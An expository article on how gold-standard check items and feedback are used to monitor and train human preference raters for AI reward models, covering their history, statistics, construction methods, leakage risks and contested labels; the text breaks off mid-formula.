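# Gold-standard check items and calibration feedback for preference raters

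## What gold items and calibration feedback are

Companies that build AI chat systems pay people to judge the systems' answers, then train the systems on those judgments. These people, called preference raters, choose the better of two or more answers or grade a single one. Anthropic, for instance, engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage of its Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. Re-checking every judgment would cost about as much as making it, so organisers mix in some items whose correct judgment they already know, called gold-standard check items or gold items. They score each rater on these items and often tell the rater the result. The main question about gold items is whether raters who improve on them also become harder to fool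 with persuasive wrong answers.

The practice of checking raters with known answers came from crowdsourcing, the hiring of many strangers online for small tasks. *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data* describes unpaid tests that Su, Pavlov and colleagues posted in the autumn of 2006. Each test had 20 or 21 questions with known answers, and the scores decided who could take on the paid work. By 2010 the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower was putting such questions into the paid work itself, as described in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010).

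### From one judgment to a trained system

A rater might compare two answers to a user who asked whether a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes will arrive before 11:00. Answer A is "Yes, an hour brings the train to 10:40 and the remaining quarter of an hour to 10:55, so there are five minutes to spare." Answer B is "No, it arrives at 11:05." The rater clicks on one of them and moves on to the next pair.

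The click becomes a small record. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write it as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the user's question, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is 1 if the rater preferred the first and 0 if the second. The company collects a great many of these records and uses them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, an estimate of how well raters would like that answer. The usual link between the numbers and the clicks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

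P(rater prefers y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns high probability to the raters' choices. The company then has the AI system write new answers, scores them with the reward model without needing a person to read them, and changes the system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

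One wrong click does little harm, but repeated ones can do a lot. If raters often choose answer A in pairs like the one about the train, the reward model will tend to give high scores to arithmetic laid out in neat steps, whether or not it is correct, and training will push the AI system to produce more of it. The company also can't easily trace the fault back to a rater. Liu and colleagues point out that training data mix judgments from many sources, including AI systems, so the finished model's performance doesn't measure any one person's work.

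### Gold items and the checks that resemble them

The train question could serve as a gold item because the organiser can calculate the answer. An ordinary item is one in the rating queue whose correct judgment nobody knows in advance. Gold accuracy is the share of gold items on which a rater gives the known correct judgment, so a rater who gets 45 of 50 right has a gold accuracy of 90%. In their survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018) explain that gold items are attractive because software can check the answers automatically, and the results can be used to estimate how accurate the whole output is and how far to trust each worker.

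Preference work fits this scheme less well than most crowdsourcing does. Whether a picture contains a zebra has a right answer, but two birthday poems may appeal to different people. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on collecting preferences from ordinary chatbot users, states that correct labels for preference data often don't exist. Gold items can therefore cover only the tasks that have a right answer or on which nearly everyone agrees. The "known" answer may be a sum that anyone can check or the shared verdict of a few experts, depending on how the organiser built the item.

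An instructed check looks similar to a gold item but measures something else. It tells the rater which option to choose, as in Liu and colleagues' example, "Please select the first option", which is added to an otherwise normal comparison. Passing shows only that the rater read the text. The literature uses these terms loosely. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), a study of how crowd workers' quality holds up over time, uses "attention checks" to mean questions with known answers. Some were very easy, such as one that showed workers the description "A very tall sailboat" beside a picture of a woman in a white dress. These questions are gold items in the sense used here, though the easy ones test little beyond attention.

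The other related check is the repeated item. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, at least 20 other items later, and comparing the two judgments. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training process described above.) Repetition needs no correct answer, so it also works on items such as birthday poems. However, it measures only consistency, so it won't catch a rater who makes the same mistake both times.

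Gold items can be hidden or visible. Hidden gold looks like any other item, and the organiser privately uses the results to weight a rater's judgments or to drop the rater. With visible gold, raters learn that an item is gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for gold questions that give workers feedback on their accuracy as they work. Labelling an item as gold in advance encourages extra care on that item alone, whereas telling raters after they answer keeps their judgment as natural as it would be on hidden gold and still lets them learn from the item.

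### Two meanings of calibration, and two kinds of feedback

In rating operations, "calibration" usually means getting raters to apply a shared standard, which is better called norming. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), the graduate students who judged insights drawn from data charts went through such a "calibration phase". Before the main rating began, they reviewed a pilot sequence together for each dataset, discussed how each of them interpreted the scoring guide, and agreed on common criteria.

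Psychologists and forecasters use "calibration" differently, to mean confidence calibration, which is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated rater is correct on 80% of the judgments they make at 80% confidence.

A rater can be well normed but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a rater agrees with the team's standard on 85 of 100 gold items, while her colleagues average 80. She says she is certain on 50 of the items and gets 42 right. On the other 50 she reports 55% confidence, little better than a guess, and gets 43 right, so her confidence is no guide to her accuracy. A colleague agrees with the standard on only 60 of the 100 items and reports 60% confidence on every one. He is perfectly calibrated, but his judgments are poor. An organiser who wanted to send doubtful items to a second rater could not use her reports to find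 them, or his, because he gives the same number every time.

If the shared standard is mistaken, for example because the senior raters who set it overvalue tidy step-by-step answers, norming will spread the mistake through the team.

Feedback on gold items comes in two forms. Outcome feedback tells a person the correct answer after each judgment. In Le and colleagues' study, workers who missed a known item saw a message giving the right answer and the reason for it. Performance feedback summarises many judgments, such as "You were right on 81% of your last 200 gold items, and on 70% of those where you reported 90% confidence." "Calibration feedback" can cover both forms, but it can also refer to norming or to confidence, so a claim that it "works" should specify what raters were told and what improved.

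### Three ways to go wrong, and three jobs for a gold item

Le and colleagues sorted bad crowd work into two types. Some workers try honestly but misunderstand what the task's designer wants, and others answer as fast as they can to collect the money. For preference rating, a third cause matters at least as much. A rater may read carefully, know enough to judge, and still choose the wrong answer because its argument convinced her. In the train example, a rater who picks answer A may be able to add 85 minutes to 9:40, but she followed the steps, thought they sounded right, and didn't redo the sum. The workers Le and colleagues studied had little chance to make this kind of error because they were matching product listings to search queries, and a listing doesn't contain an argument that it matches the query.

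Raters can err because they make too little effort, lack skill, or are persuaded into a wrong judgment. Gold items can be used to select raters, deter carelessness, or teach judgment.

Selecting means using gold scores to decide who works, or whose judgments count. It removes people who habitually rush and, if the test measures the skill, people who lack it. Su and colleagues got mixed results. When they limited a brand-name extraction task to workers who had scored at least 75% on the test, 76.8% of answers were correct, against 67.6% when the task was open to all. When they limited a task of sorting products by age group to workers who had scored at least 57%, 86.3% of answers were correct, against 94.4% when it was open to all. Each run had only 10 to 29 workers, so a few individuals could have changed the result.

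Gold items can deter careless work among the raters who stay on a project. If raters know that the queue contains gold items, can't tell which they are, and could lose pay or access by missing them, they have a reason to rate every item carefully. Deterrence only addresses low effort, and doesn't give raters knowledge they lack, such as chemistry.

Teaching raters who lack skill requires giving them feedback, which reveals the gold items at some point. Le and colleagues combined teaching with selection. Workers had to complete 20 known items successfully before starting, then met five more for every 20 search results they judged. They received an explanation for each miss and lost access to the task if their accuracy stayed low after a warning. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large preference dataset, describes a similar combination. Attention tests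 made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and the organisers gave struggling raters extra guidance and removed more than 350 who failed several checks. Once the organiser has explained an item's answer, the item no longer measures much if the same rater, or someone the rater talks to, meets it again.

None of these jobs is an obvious remedy for persuasion, and a small extension of the Bradley–Terry formula suggests that deterrence could even make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues multiply the difference r₁ − r₂ by an effort level θ, between 0 and 1. Say the correct answer deserves a lead of 2 points. A rater at full effort (θ = 1) picks it 88% of the time, one at θ = 0.25 picks it 62% of the time, and one who clicks at random picks it half the time. Lower effort moves the rate towards 50% but never below it, so careless raters' errors would largely cancel out over many judgments.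 Their model has no term for persuasion, but suppose the wrong answer's tidy reasoning adds 3 points to its score for anyone who reads it. The correct answer now trails by 1 point, so the full-effort rater picks it 27% of the time and the rater at θ = 0.25 picks it 44% of the time. With these invented numbers, a check that raised effort would lower accuracy, and adding raters would not cancel the errors because they all favour the wrong answer.

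The arithmetic holds only if raters put the extra effort into following the argument. If they put it into redoing the sum, the 3 points disappear and effort helps again. Finding out what raters do with the extra effort would take an experiment.

### The vocabulary of being fooled

A persuasive wrong answer is an incorrect answer whose argument, evidence or style leads people to accept it. A polished wrong answer that fools nobody doesn't qualify. Experiments are needed to measure how often AI answers mislead raters in this way.

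The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts as correct. It is the natural first measure of how easily someone is fooled, but it can mislead on its own, since a rater who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero. Two other terms address this problem: discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject, whatever the answer.

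Signal detection theory separates a rater's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from her overall tendency to accept answers. Its standard measure of that ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right answers she accepts, F is the share of wrong answers she accepts (the false positive rate), and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, a rater might accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones before a training course that warns about deceptive AI answers, and 70% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones after it. Her d′ barely changes, from 1.53 to 1.56, even though her false positive rate falls by 25 percentage points. She has become more suspicious but hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and she now rejects 30% of the right answers, up from 10%.

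Response bias can also inflate a rater's accuracy. In the test set that Le and colleagues used, about 83% of the search results belonged in the category "Not Matching", so a worker who gave every result that label would have scored about 83% without telling the categories apart. Raters who choose between two answers can be biased too, for example towards the longer answer or the one on the left.

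Transfer is improvement on items that differ from those used in training. It is near when the difference is small, as when a rater who learned from gold items with faulty train times catches a faulty recipe conversion. It is far when the difference is large, as when the same rater spots a made-up precedent in a fluent legal argument. Researchers can measure transfer only with items whose answers they know and the rater has never seen, because ordinary items have no known answer to score against. The main questions are whether practice and feedback on gold items transfer to persuasive wrong answers outside the gold set, and whether any fall in the false positive rate comes from better discrimination between right and wrong answers or only from a greater readiness to say no.

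## How gold items are made and used in working rating operations

To test whether raters catch persuasive wrong answers, an organiser needs examples labelled with the correct judgment. These are hard to get because most ways of making gold items depend on a person or a model noticing the error.

### Labels from agreement

The simplest way to make gold items is to ask several careful people and keep the items on which they agree. *QuALITY* (2021), which built a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, combined the question writer's answer with those of annotators who worked without a time limit. It kept a question only if more than half of these people chose the same answer and most annotators called the question answerable and unambiguous. This left 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%). Three new people then answered each of 367 questions, and their majority answer matched the label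 93.5% of the time. For the other 6.5%, we can't tell from the votes alone whether the new majority or the original label was wrong.

Voting removes individual mistakes but not shared ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that if stressful working conditions push many raters' preferences in the same direction, quality control based on agreement won't remove the shift. They offer this as a hypothesis without data, but the same reasoning applies to persuasive wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer fools 30% of experts, and the organiser keeps an item only if three experts agree. The item enters the gold set with the right label 34% of the time and the wrong label 3% of the time, and otherwise the organiser drops it. If the answer fools 70% of experts, the item gets the wrong label 34% of the time and the right one 3% of the time.

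Giving the people who set the labels better conditions than the raters will have helps. About half of the questions in *QuALITY* are ones that most people got wrong when they had to hurry but that unhurried annotators agreed on. The three newcomers' majority matched the label on 89.1% of these questions and on 97.0% of the others. An organiser could do the same with preference items by giving experts a day and a library to assess an answer that raters will judge in minutes. The gold set can then include errors that a quick reader would miss, but not errors that the experts also miss.

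Gold items cost more when several workers check each label. In *QA-Align* (2021), workers matched information shared by two sentences. An instance cost 82 cents when two workers labelled it and a third arbitrated, but 30 cents when one worker labelled it. Choosing items that nobody would argue about is cheaper. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how people annotated a dataset, describes a project whose research team labelled some tweets itself, choosing ones it expected everyone to agree were unoffensive or highly offensive. Such tweets can catch raters who aren't reading, but not mistakes that attentive raters might make.

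### Labels from a mechanical check

Some tasks have tests that determine the correct answer without relying on anyone's opinion. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used hard programming problems like those in coding contests. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT, ran them against each problem's tests, and paired one that passed with one that failed. Contractors from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training data had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Their accuracy fell markedly as the problems got harder. With enough sampling, the researchers could assemble pairs that the contractors struggled to tell apart.

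Gold items labeled by a test suite can include persuasive wrong answers and still have the correct label, because confident comments and a neat layout don't affect the test results. The same is true of arithmetic and of questions whose answers can be looked up in a reliable record. This method leaves out errors that can't be checked mechanically, such as a flaw in legal advice or in a summary of conflicting medical studies. The label also reflects only what the test covers. A program that passes may still be insecure, so a rater told to judge overall quality may have good reason to prefer another program that failed.

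### Errors that people insert or catch

McAleese and colleagues needed a larger supply of known errors for most of their work, because they were training a model, CriticGPT, to write comments that point out bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to write an explanation of each bug as though they had found it in a code review. The researchers asked the contractors to run an AI critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both AI critics and the research team to find.

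This method gives a trustworthy comparison even when nobody knows whether the original answer was sound, because the altered version has all the original's faults and one more. However, it tends to produce errors that a rater can find by checking whether each line follows from the one before. If a contractor takes a correct worked answer to the train question and changes the final 11:05 to 10:55, the last line no longer follows from the previous one. The persuasive answer A treats 85 minutes as an hour and a quarter, and the rest of its arithmetic is consistent with that mistake. A contractor can rebuild a whole answer around an error like that, but it takes more work than changing a number.

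Gold items can be made from errors that raters have already caught, instead of errors inserted on purpose. McAleese and colleagues compared the two sources. Their caught bugs came from programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear fault. These bugs were easier for people to find and less severe on average than the inserted ones. They were also more natural, since a model had made them unprompted, but they included only bugs that a person had already spotted.

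Another part of the same work gives some idea of how many errors are missing from a gold set of caught errors. The researchers took a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and had CriticGPT critique each one. Where the critique named a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases they reported a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had faulted, and a critique can mislead the person reading it. Still, many of these errors had got past one paid rater, which would have kept them out of a gold set of caught errors, and a second rater would probably have missed them too.

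Inserted errors also underrepresent some types of error, and this affected what CriticGPT learned. One version, trained mostly on inserted bugs, had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on caught ones, and the researchers found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted ones. Raters who get feedback only on inserted errors could narrow their attention in the same way, though a model's training is a loose guide to a person's. The comparison also dates from 2024 and covers short pieces of code, mostly Python, from models of the GPT-4 generation. McAleese and colleagues named the difference between inserted and natural errors as a limitation of their method and suggested training models, rather than people, to insert the errors, which might bring them closer to the mistakes that models really make.

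Software can also alter correct answers by rule. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, report that Oleson and colleagues used a method called programmatic gold in 2011 to generate gold items by program, which raised the number of gold items per question at little extra cost. A rule for train questions might add ten minutes to the arrival time in every correct answer. The gold set then contains only errors that someone wrote a rule for, and raters who get feedback may learn the rule.

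### Pairs that a reward model scores as certain

Liu and colleagues proposed finding gold items without editing anything, by using an existing reward model to search the queue for pairs where it seems beyond doubt which answer is better.

1. Take the unlabelled pairs in the queue and let the reward model score both answers in each pair.
2. Turn the two scores into p, the estimated probability that a rater prefers the first answer, with the Bradley–Terry formula.
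3. Compute the certainty of the pair, c = 2 · |1/2 − p|. Equal scores give a certainty of 0. A lead of 2 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 5 points gives 0.99.
4. Rank the pairs by certainty and take the top n as gold items. The answer with the higher score becomes the known correct judgment.

Liu and colleagues add that human experts can review the selected pairs and discard unsuitable ones. To check the method, they compared the predictions of a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, with the judgments recorded in six public datasets. On the 10% of pairs with the highest certainty, the two agreed more than 90% of the time for most of the datasets. Agreement over all pairs was substantially lower. Two smaller reward models showed the same pattern.

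The six datasets differ in what their labels mean. Two contain people's choices, one between summaries and the other between answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 made the judgments in a third, UltraFeedback, so there the test measured agreement between two AI systems. RewardBench combines several collections for testing reward models. The researchers left out every pair in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, in which both answers were safe or both unsafe. They also left out ties in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots. These exclusions remove some of the pairs that are hardest to predict. Even without those pairs, 90% agreement would leave 5 disputed labels in a gold set of 50.

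Liu and colleagues take the agreement as confirmation that the reward model recovers the true preferences. That is fair for matters of taste, where raters' preferences are all there is to recover, but not for matters of fact, where the reward model may have learned raters' mistakes.

Suppose the reward model has learned from judgments of many pairs like the one about the train. If nearly all the raters recognised the tidy answers as wrong, the correct answer gets a clear lead and the pair becomes a gold item, but an easy one. If the raters split, the two scores are close and the pair is excluded. If nearly all the raters were fooled, the wrong answer gets a clear lead and the pair enters the gold set with that answer marked as correct. None of these cases produces the correctly labelled item the organiser needs, one that fools many raters. That would take a reward model that had learned to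 detect the error from a better source than raters' judgments, or experts who caught the mistake at the filtering stage.

The method strongly favours obvious pairs, as the top of its ranking shows. Liu and colleagues took the two most certain pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, for which a reward model put the probability of the preferred answer above 99.99%, equivalent to a reward lead of more than 9 points. In one of them, a user asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One answer suggests talking to family, friends or a therapist, and the other explains how to turn the ex's friends against them. A rater picking the safer answer has to read both but needs little judgement. Liu and colleagues also want gold items to resemble the rest of the queue. These match it in format, but they are far easier than most of it because the method selects for certainty.

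### Running a gold system

According to Liu and colleagues, current annotation of AI training data relies on "an honor code or some cumbersome expert-based checking". OpenAI used expert checking in the bug study. Contractors who compared critiques had to explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced reviewer rechecked random tasks. The median contractor had 14% of their tasks reviewed. Contractors could ask about the rules in a Slack channel. Reviewers can recheck any task, including those without a gold answer, but each recheck takes a skilled person's time.

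Projects that use gold items often start with an entry test. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a collection of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, the organisers set aside about 400 texts as gold and used 100 of them for the test. Candidates had to score above 70% on both sentiment and emotion, and the organisers hired the three highest scorers. For *QA-Align*, the organisers used a "trap" task to select an initial pool of workers, who then read detailed guidelines, answered a survey and completed three practice rounds with detailed feedback. The organisers kept six of the best. In their survey, Hettiachchi and colleagues advise that an entry test should cover the different questions in the task and be hard enough that nobody can pass without understanding the instructions. They also warn that training can bias the results, depending on which examples the organiser selects.

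After the entry test, rating projects also check raters during the work. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) put hidden test questions among the arguments that crowd workers rated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Meta's paper on its Community Alignment preference dataset, reports the most detailed set of rules for preference work.

| Project | Checks among the work | Pass mark | What happens below it |
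|---|---|---|---|
| *CrowdWorkSheets* example | 5 in every 40 questions: 1 instructed check, 2 repeated items, 2 tweets with a known label | No more than 1 error in the 5 | The team discards the batch (12% of the data in all) |
| *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* | A hidden question before 1 in 5 arguments | No more than 20% wrong | The organisers remove the worker and ignore their judgments (typically 5–10% of workers) |
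| *MultiProSE* | Gold texts equal to 5% of the corpus | Trust score of 70% | The organisers discard all the annotator's work |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 9.4% of training tasks | 1 failure per rater, and 85% passed in each queue | The organisers remove the rater, or hold the queue back |

A pass mark is hard to interpret without knowing what the check tests. In the argument project, the hidden questions tested whether workers could tell if an argument was for or against its topic, while the task was to judge the argument's quality. Workers who passed had presumably read the arguments, but they agreed only weakly about quality. Their average reliability score was 0.12, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, although the organisers had restricted the work to 600 people who had been reliable on earlier tasks.

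Community Alignment's attention tests were easy in the same way. A prompt might request an essay for a school science project, and only one of the responses would be an essay, while the others would be a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Every rater had to complete ten training tasks, and the organisers removed anyone who failed two tests. Tests made up 9.4% of tasks, so a rater met about one on average during training, and the rule could only catch those who met more than one. A second rule applied to queues of 500 raters from one country and language. Each queue would meet about 470 tests, and the whole group stayed in training if it failed more than about 70.

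The reported checks changed once the main collection began. Raters had to explain their choices in writing for 28% of annotations, auditors reviewed the explanations, and the organisers removed raters who kept writing poor ones, pasted them, or seemed to have used AI tools to write them. Written explanations are good evidence of effort, but they may not reveal that a rater was fooled, because she can repeat the argument that convinced her, and an auditor who grades the explanation without checking the facts will pass it.

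### Leaks and collusion

Raters who recognise gold items can work carefully on those alone. Hettiachchi and colleagues warn against putting a small number of gold items into a large batch, since workers could work together to identify them. Liu and colleagues give the same warning and cite a 2018 paper by Checco, Bates and Demartini that describes an attack on gold questions.

Raters can spot gold items without any skill. Suppose a project has 10,000 ordinary items, each judged by three raters, and 30 gold items that go to everyone. If four raters compare their work in a chat group, any item that all four have seen must be gold, because no ordinary item goes to more than three people.

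To close this gap, the organiser can rotate a larger pool. The imaginary project has 30,000 ordinary judgments, so making gold items 10% of what raters see takes about 3,300 more. If each gold item may appear only three times, like any other item, the organiser needs about 1,100 gold items instead of 30. Programmatic alteration and selection by a reward model are attractive at this scale because they take little human labour, but they are also the methods least likely to supply persuasive errors. Raters who compare notes may also recognise altered copies by the text that the program left unchanged.

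Organisers can also create gold items after collecting raters' answers. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a method by Hung and colleagues in which a statistical model selects the answers that would be most informative to verify, and experts check them. Raters cannot recognise the gold items, because these are chosen only after the rating is done. However, experts must work on every round, and feedback arrives late.

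A gold item's content can also give it away, as when a cruise brochure appears among school essays. McAleese and colleagues tested for this risk by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. An organiser could run such a classifier on any gold set before using it, though it wouldn't detect raters who share screenshots. Feedback also gives items away, and *MultiProSE* told annotators whenever they got a gold text wrong.

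Some countermeasures monitor the raters rather than change the items. The survey by Hettiachchi and colleagues lists algorithms that detect collusion from the similarity of workers' answers, and others that flag careless workers by how long they take. Similarity is hard to interpret in preference work because norming is meant to make raters' answers more alike, and raters who fall for the same persuasive argument will give the same wrong answer without communicating.

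### Preferences that have no correct answer

A more basic objection is that some pairs, like the two birthday poems, have no correct choice. Liu and colleagues themselves print several, such as two accounts of the history of the bed that both run from simple platforms in ancient times to adjustable modern ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If each applies their own reading consistently, they can disagree without any of them making a mistake. A gold item on such a pair would penalise raters who don't share the organiser's reading, and the reward model would learn that reading as if everyone held it. Meta's instructions for Community Alignment told raters to rely solely on their own opinion and not to consider what the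 company might value.

The usual reply is to restrict gold items to differences that depend little on taste: whether an answer is factually correct, whether it is safe, and whether it does what the user asked. Community Alignment's tests fit this rule, since they checked only whether a response was relevant to the request. The rule is also compatible with the view of Ghafouri and colleagues, who think raters' preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The restriction does little harm to the study of persuasion, because an answer can be wrong only if it gets a fact wrong or fails to meet a requirement.

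Safety is the least secure of the three. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the PluriHarms dataset, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Many safety judgments seem to depend on wording, so an organiser has to limit gold items on safety to flagrant cases.

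Even when the gold items are restricted, removing raters who fail them can affect the rest of the data. In PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That filter used consistency, not gold accuracy, but a gold filter could have a similar effect. A project that means only to drop careless raters may also change whose view of harm the reward model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves the reward model.

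Passing a gold check on clear cases also doesn't guarantee steady judgment elsewhere. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on unambiguous items. In PRISM, another preference dataset, one person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though it offered little to judge: the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers its help. The repeated-item checks that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would reveal such a rater, but gold items on facts would not.

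### When the gold label is wrong

Even when gold items are restricted to facts and safety, competent raters can contest some of the labels. Liu and colleagues scored their raters on safety pairs, including one in which a user asks for workarounds to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One answer says that no legal workarounds exist. The other suggests public-domain works and fair dealing, among other things. Raters had to choose the safer answer, and a reward model put the probability of the recorded choice above 90%. A rater who thinks of infringement will probably choose the refusal, but one who knows that using public-domain works is legal will see that the refusal is false and could reasonably prefer the other answer.

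Wrong gold labels do the most damage when the experts who set them were fooled by the answers. Suppose a gold set of 50 items contains 3 wrong answers that fooled the experts and are labelled "correct". A rater who judges every item correctly scores 47 out of 50, or 94%. A rater who is fooled by the same 3 answers and makes one mistake elsewhere scores 98%. If the organiser pays a bonus above 95%, only the fooled rater gets it. Outcome feedback makes this worse, because each time the better rater rejects one of the 3 answers, she receives a message that it was right, possibly with an explanation.

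Organisers need to give raters a way to challenge a gold label, and the person who wrote the label is a poor judge of the challenge. In the bug study, contractors compared AI critiques with a "gold critique" they had written themselves. They typically rated their own critique higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally admitted that a model's was more helpful. A third person who doesn't know the label, like the arbitrator in *QA-Align*, has less reason to defend it, but an arbitrator with no more time or information than the first experts may be misled by the same argument.

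Organisers could also look for bad labels by flagging gold items that otherwise accurate raters often miss. The label on a flagged item may be wrong, or it may be right and the wrong answer may be persuasive enough to fool good raters. Deleting every flagged item to avoid disputes would also remove the correctly labelled ones, which could have measured how easily raters are fooled. To tell the two cases apart, organisers need a source of truth that doesn't depend on how many people were convinced, such as a test suite, a calculation or an original document.

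## What theory says a gold score can show about a rater

Even when every gold label is correct, a gold score is only an estimate of the rater's accuracy on items of that kind. A rater who gets 18 of 20 gold items right scores 90%, but she might have got 16 or 20 right on another 20 items of the same kind.

### How much one score can prove

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of items. For 18 of 20 it runs from 77% to 103%, and for 20 of 20 it has no width at all, as though a perfect score removed all doubt. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the Wald interval captures the true value erratically. For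 small samples they recommend the Wilson interval, among others:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 18 of 20, the top of the fraction is 0.996 ± 0.163 and the bottom is 1.192, so the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. For 90 of 100, the same accuracy, it runs from about 83% to 94%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, prefer exact intervals, which use the probability of each possible count directly. These are slightly wider (68% to 99% for 18 of 20), so organisers who rely on them will check a few more items than they need, which Klie and colleagues think is better than checking too few.

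Suppose a project wants raters who are right at least 85% of the time and tests each of them on 20 items. A rater who gets 14 right scores 70%, but her Wilson interval still just reaches 85%. Only a score of 13 or lower is clear evidence that a rater falls short. The test also can't show that a rater meets the standard, because even 20 out of 20 gives an interval that starts at 84%. Twenty items will expose most raters who click at random, but they won't separate good raters from middling ones.

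Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms*, compare a worker who gets 1 of 3 tasks wrong with one who gets 10 of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the first may have been unlucky. They also note that firing many good workers can give an employer a bad reputation in a crowdsourcing market and make it harder to attract other workers.

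An organiser who has to decide anyway can choose in advance which mistakes to risk. Klie and colleagues borrow a method from manufacturing called acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks part of a batch and then accepts or rejects all of it. The inspector first sets two limits, one on the chance of rejecting a good batch and one on the chance of accepting a bad one. They apply the method to batches of annotations, but the same arithmetic works for a person:

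| Test | Chance that a rater who is right 90% of the time fails | Chance that a rater who is right 75% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, pass mark 17 | 13% | 23% |
| 100 items, pass mark 85 | 4% | 1% |

Repeating a short test makes the project much more likely to dismiss a good rater. If it runs the 20-item test every week and dismisses anyone who fails once, a rater who is right 90% of the time has only a 24% chance of lasting ten weeks. Pooling the scores would avoid this, since ten weeks of tests give 200 gold answers per rater.

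Sequential sampling reduces the number of items needed by checking them one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an error rate of 10% is acceptable, 25% is not, and the organiser tolerates a 5% risk of failing an acceptable rater and a 5% risk of passing an unacceptable one. Under the standard formula, a rater passes after 17 correct answers in a row, and each error adds about five to the number of correct answers she needs. A rater with a 10% error rate needs about 40 items on average, compared with about 70 in a fixed-length test with the same risks. Klie and colleagues report that acceptance sampling can cut the number of checks by up to half compared with estimating an error rate.

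Chance also makes it hard to tell whether feedback worked. A rater whose score rises from 80% to 90% between two sets of 20 items has given two more right answers, which often happens without any learning. Coaching only the lowest scorers makes this harder. Suppose every rater on a project is right 90% of the time and the organiser coaches those who get 16 or fewer of 20. These raters will have averaged 78%, and on the next 20 items they will average 90% even if the coaching taught them nothing. To find out whether the coaching helped, the organiser needs a comparison group that scored equally badly and got no coaching.

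### How many gold items are enough

Every gold item takes time that a rater could spend on ordinary work. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance between gold and ordinary items for tasks in which workers estimate a number, such as a price. Each worker answers ℓ items, of which k are control items with known answers. In their simplest model, a worker's answer is the true value plus a personal bias plus random noise with variance σ². The organiser estimates each worker's bias from the control items, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and averages the corrected answers of the r workers who judged each ordinary item.

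The estimate of the bias rests on k noisy answers, so it adds an error of σ²/k to the σ² already present in each answer. Averaging over r workers gives

expected squared error = (σ²/r) × (1 + 1/k)

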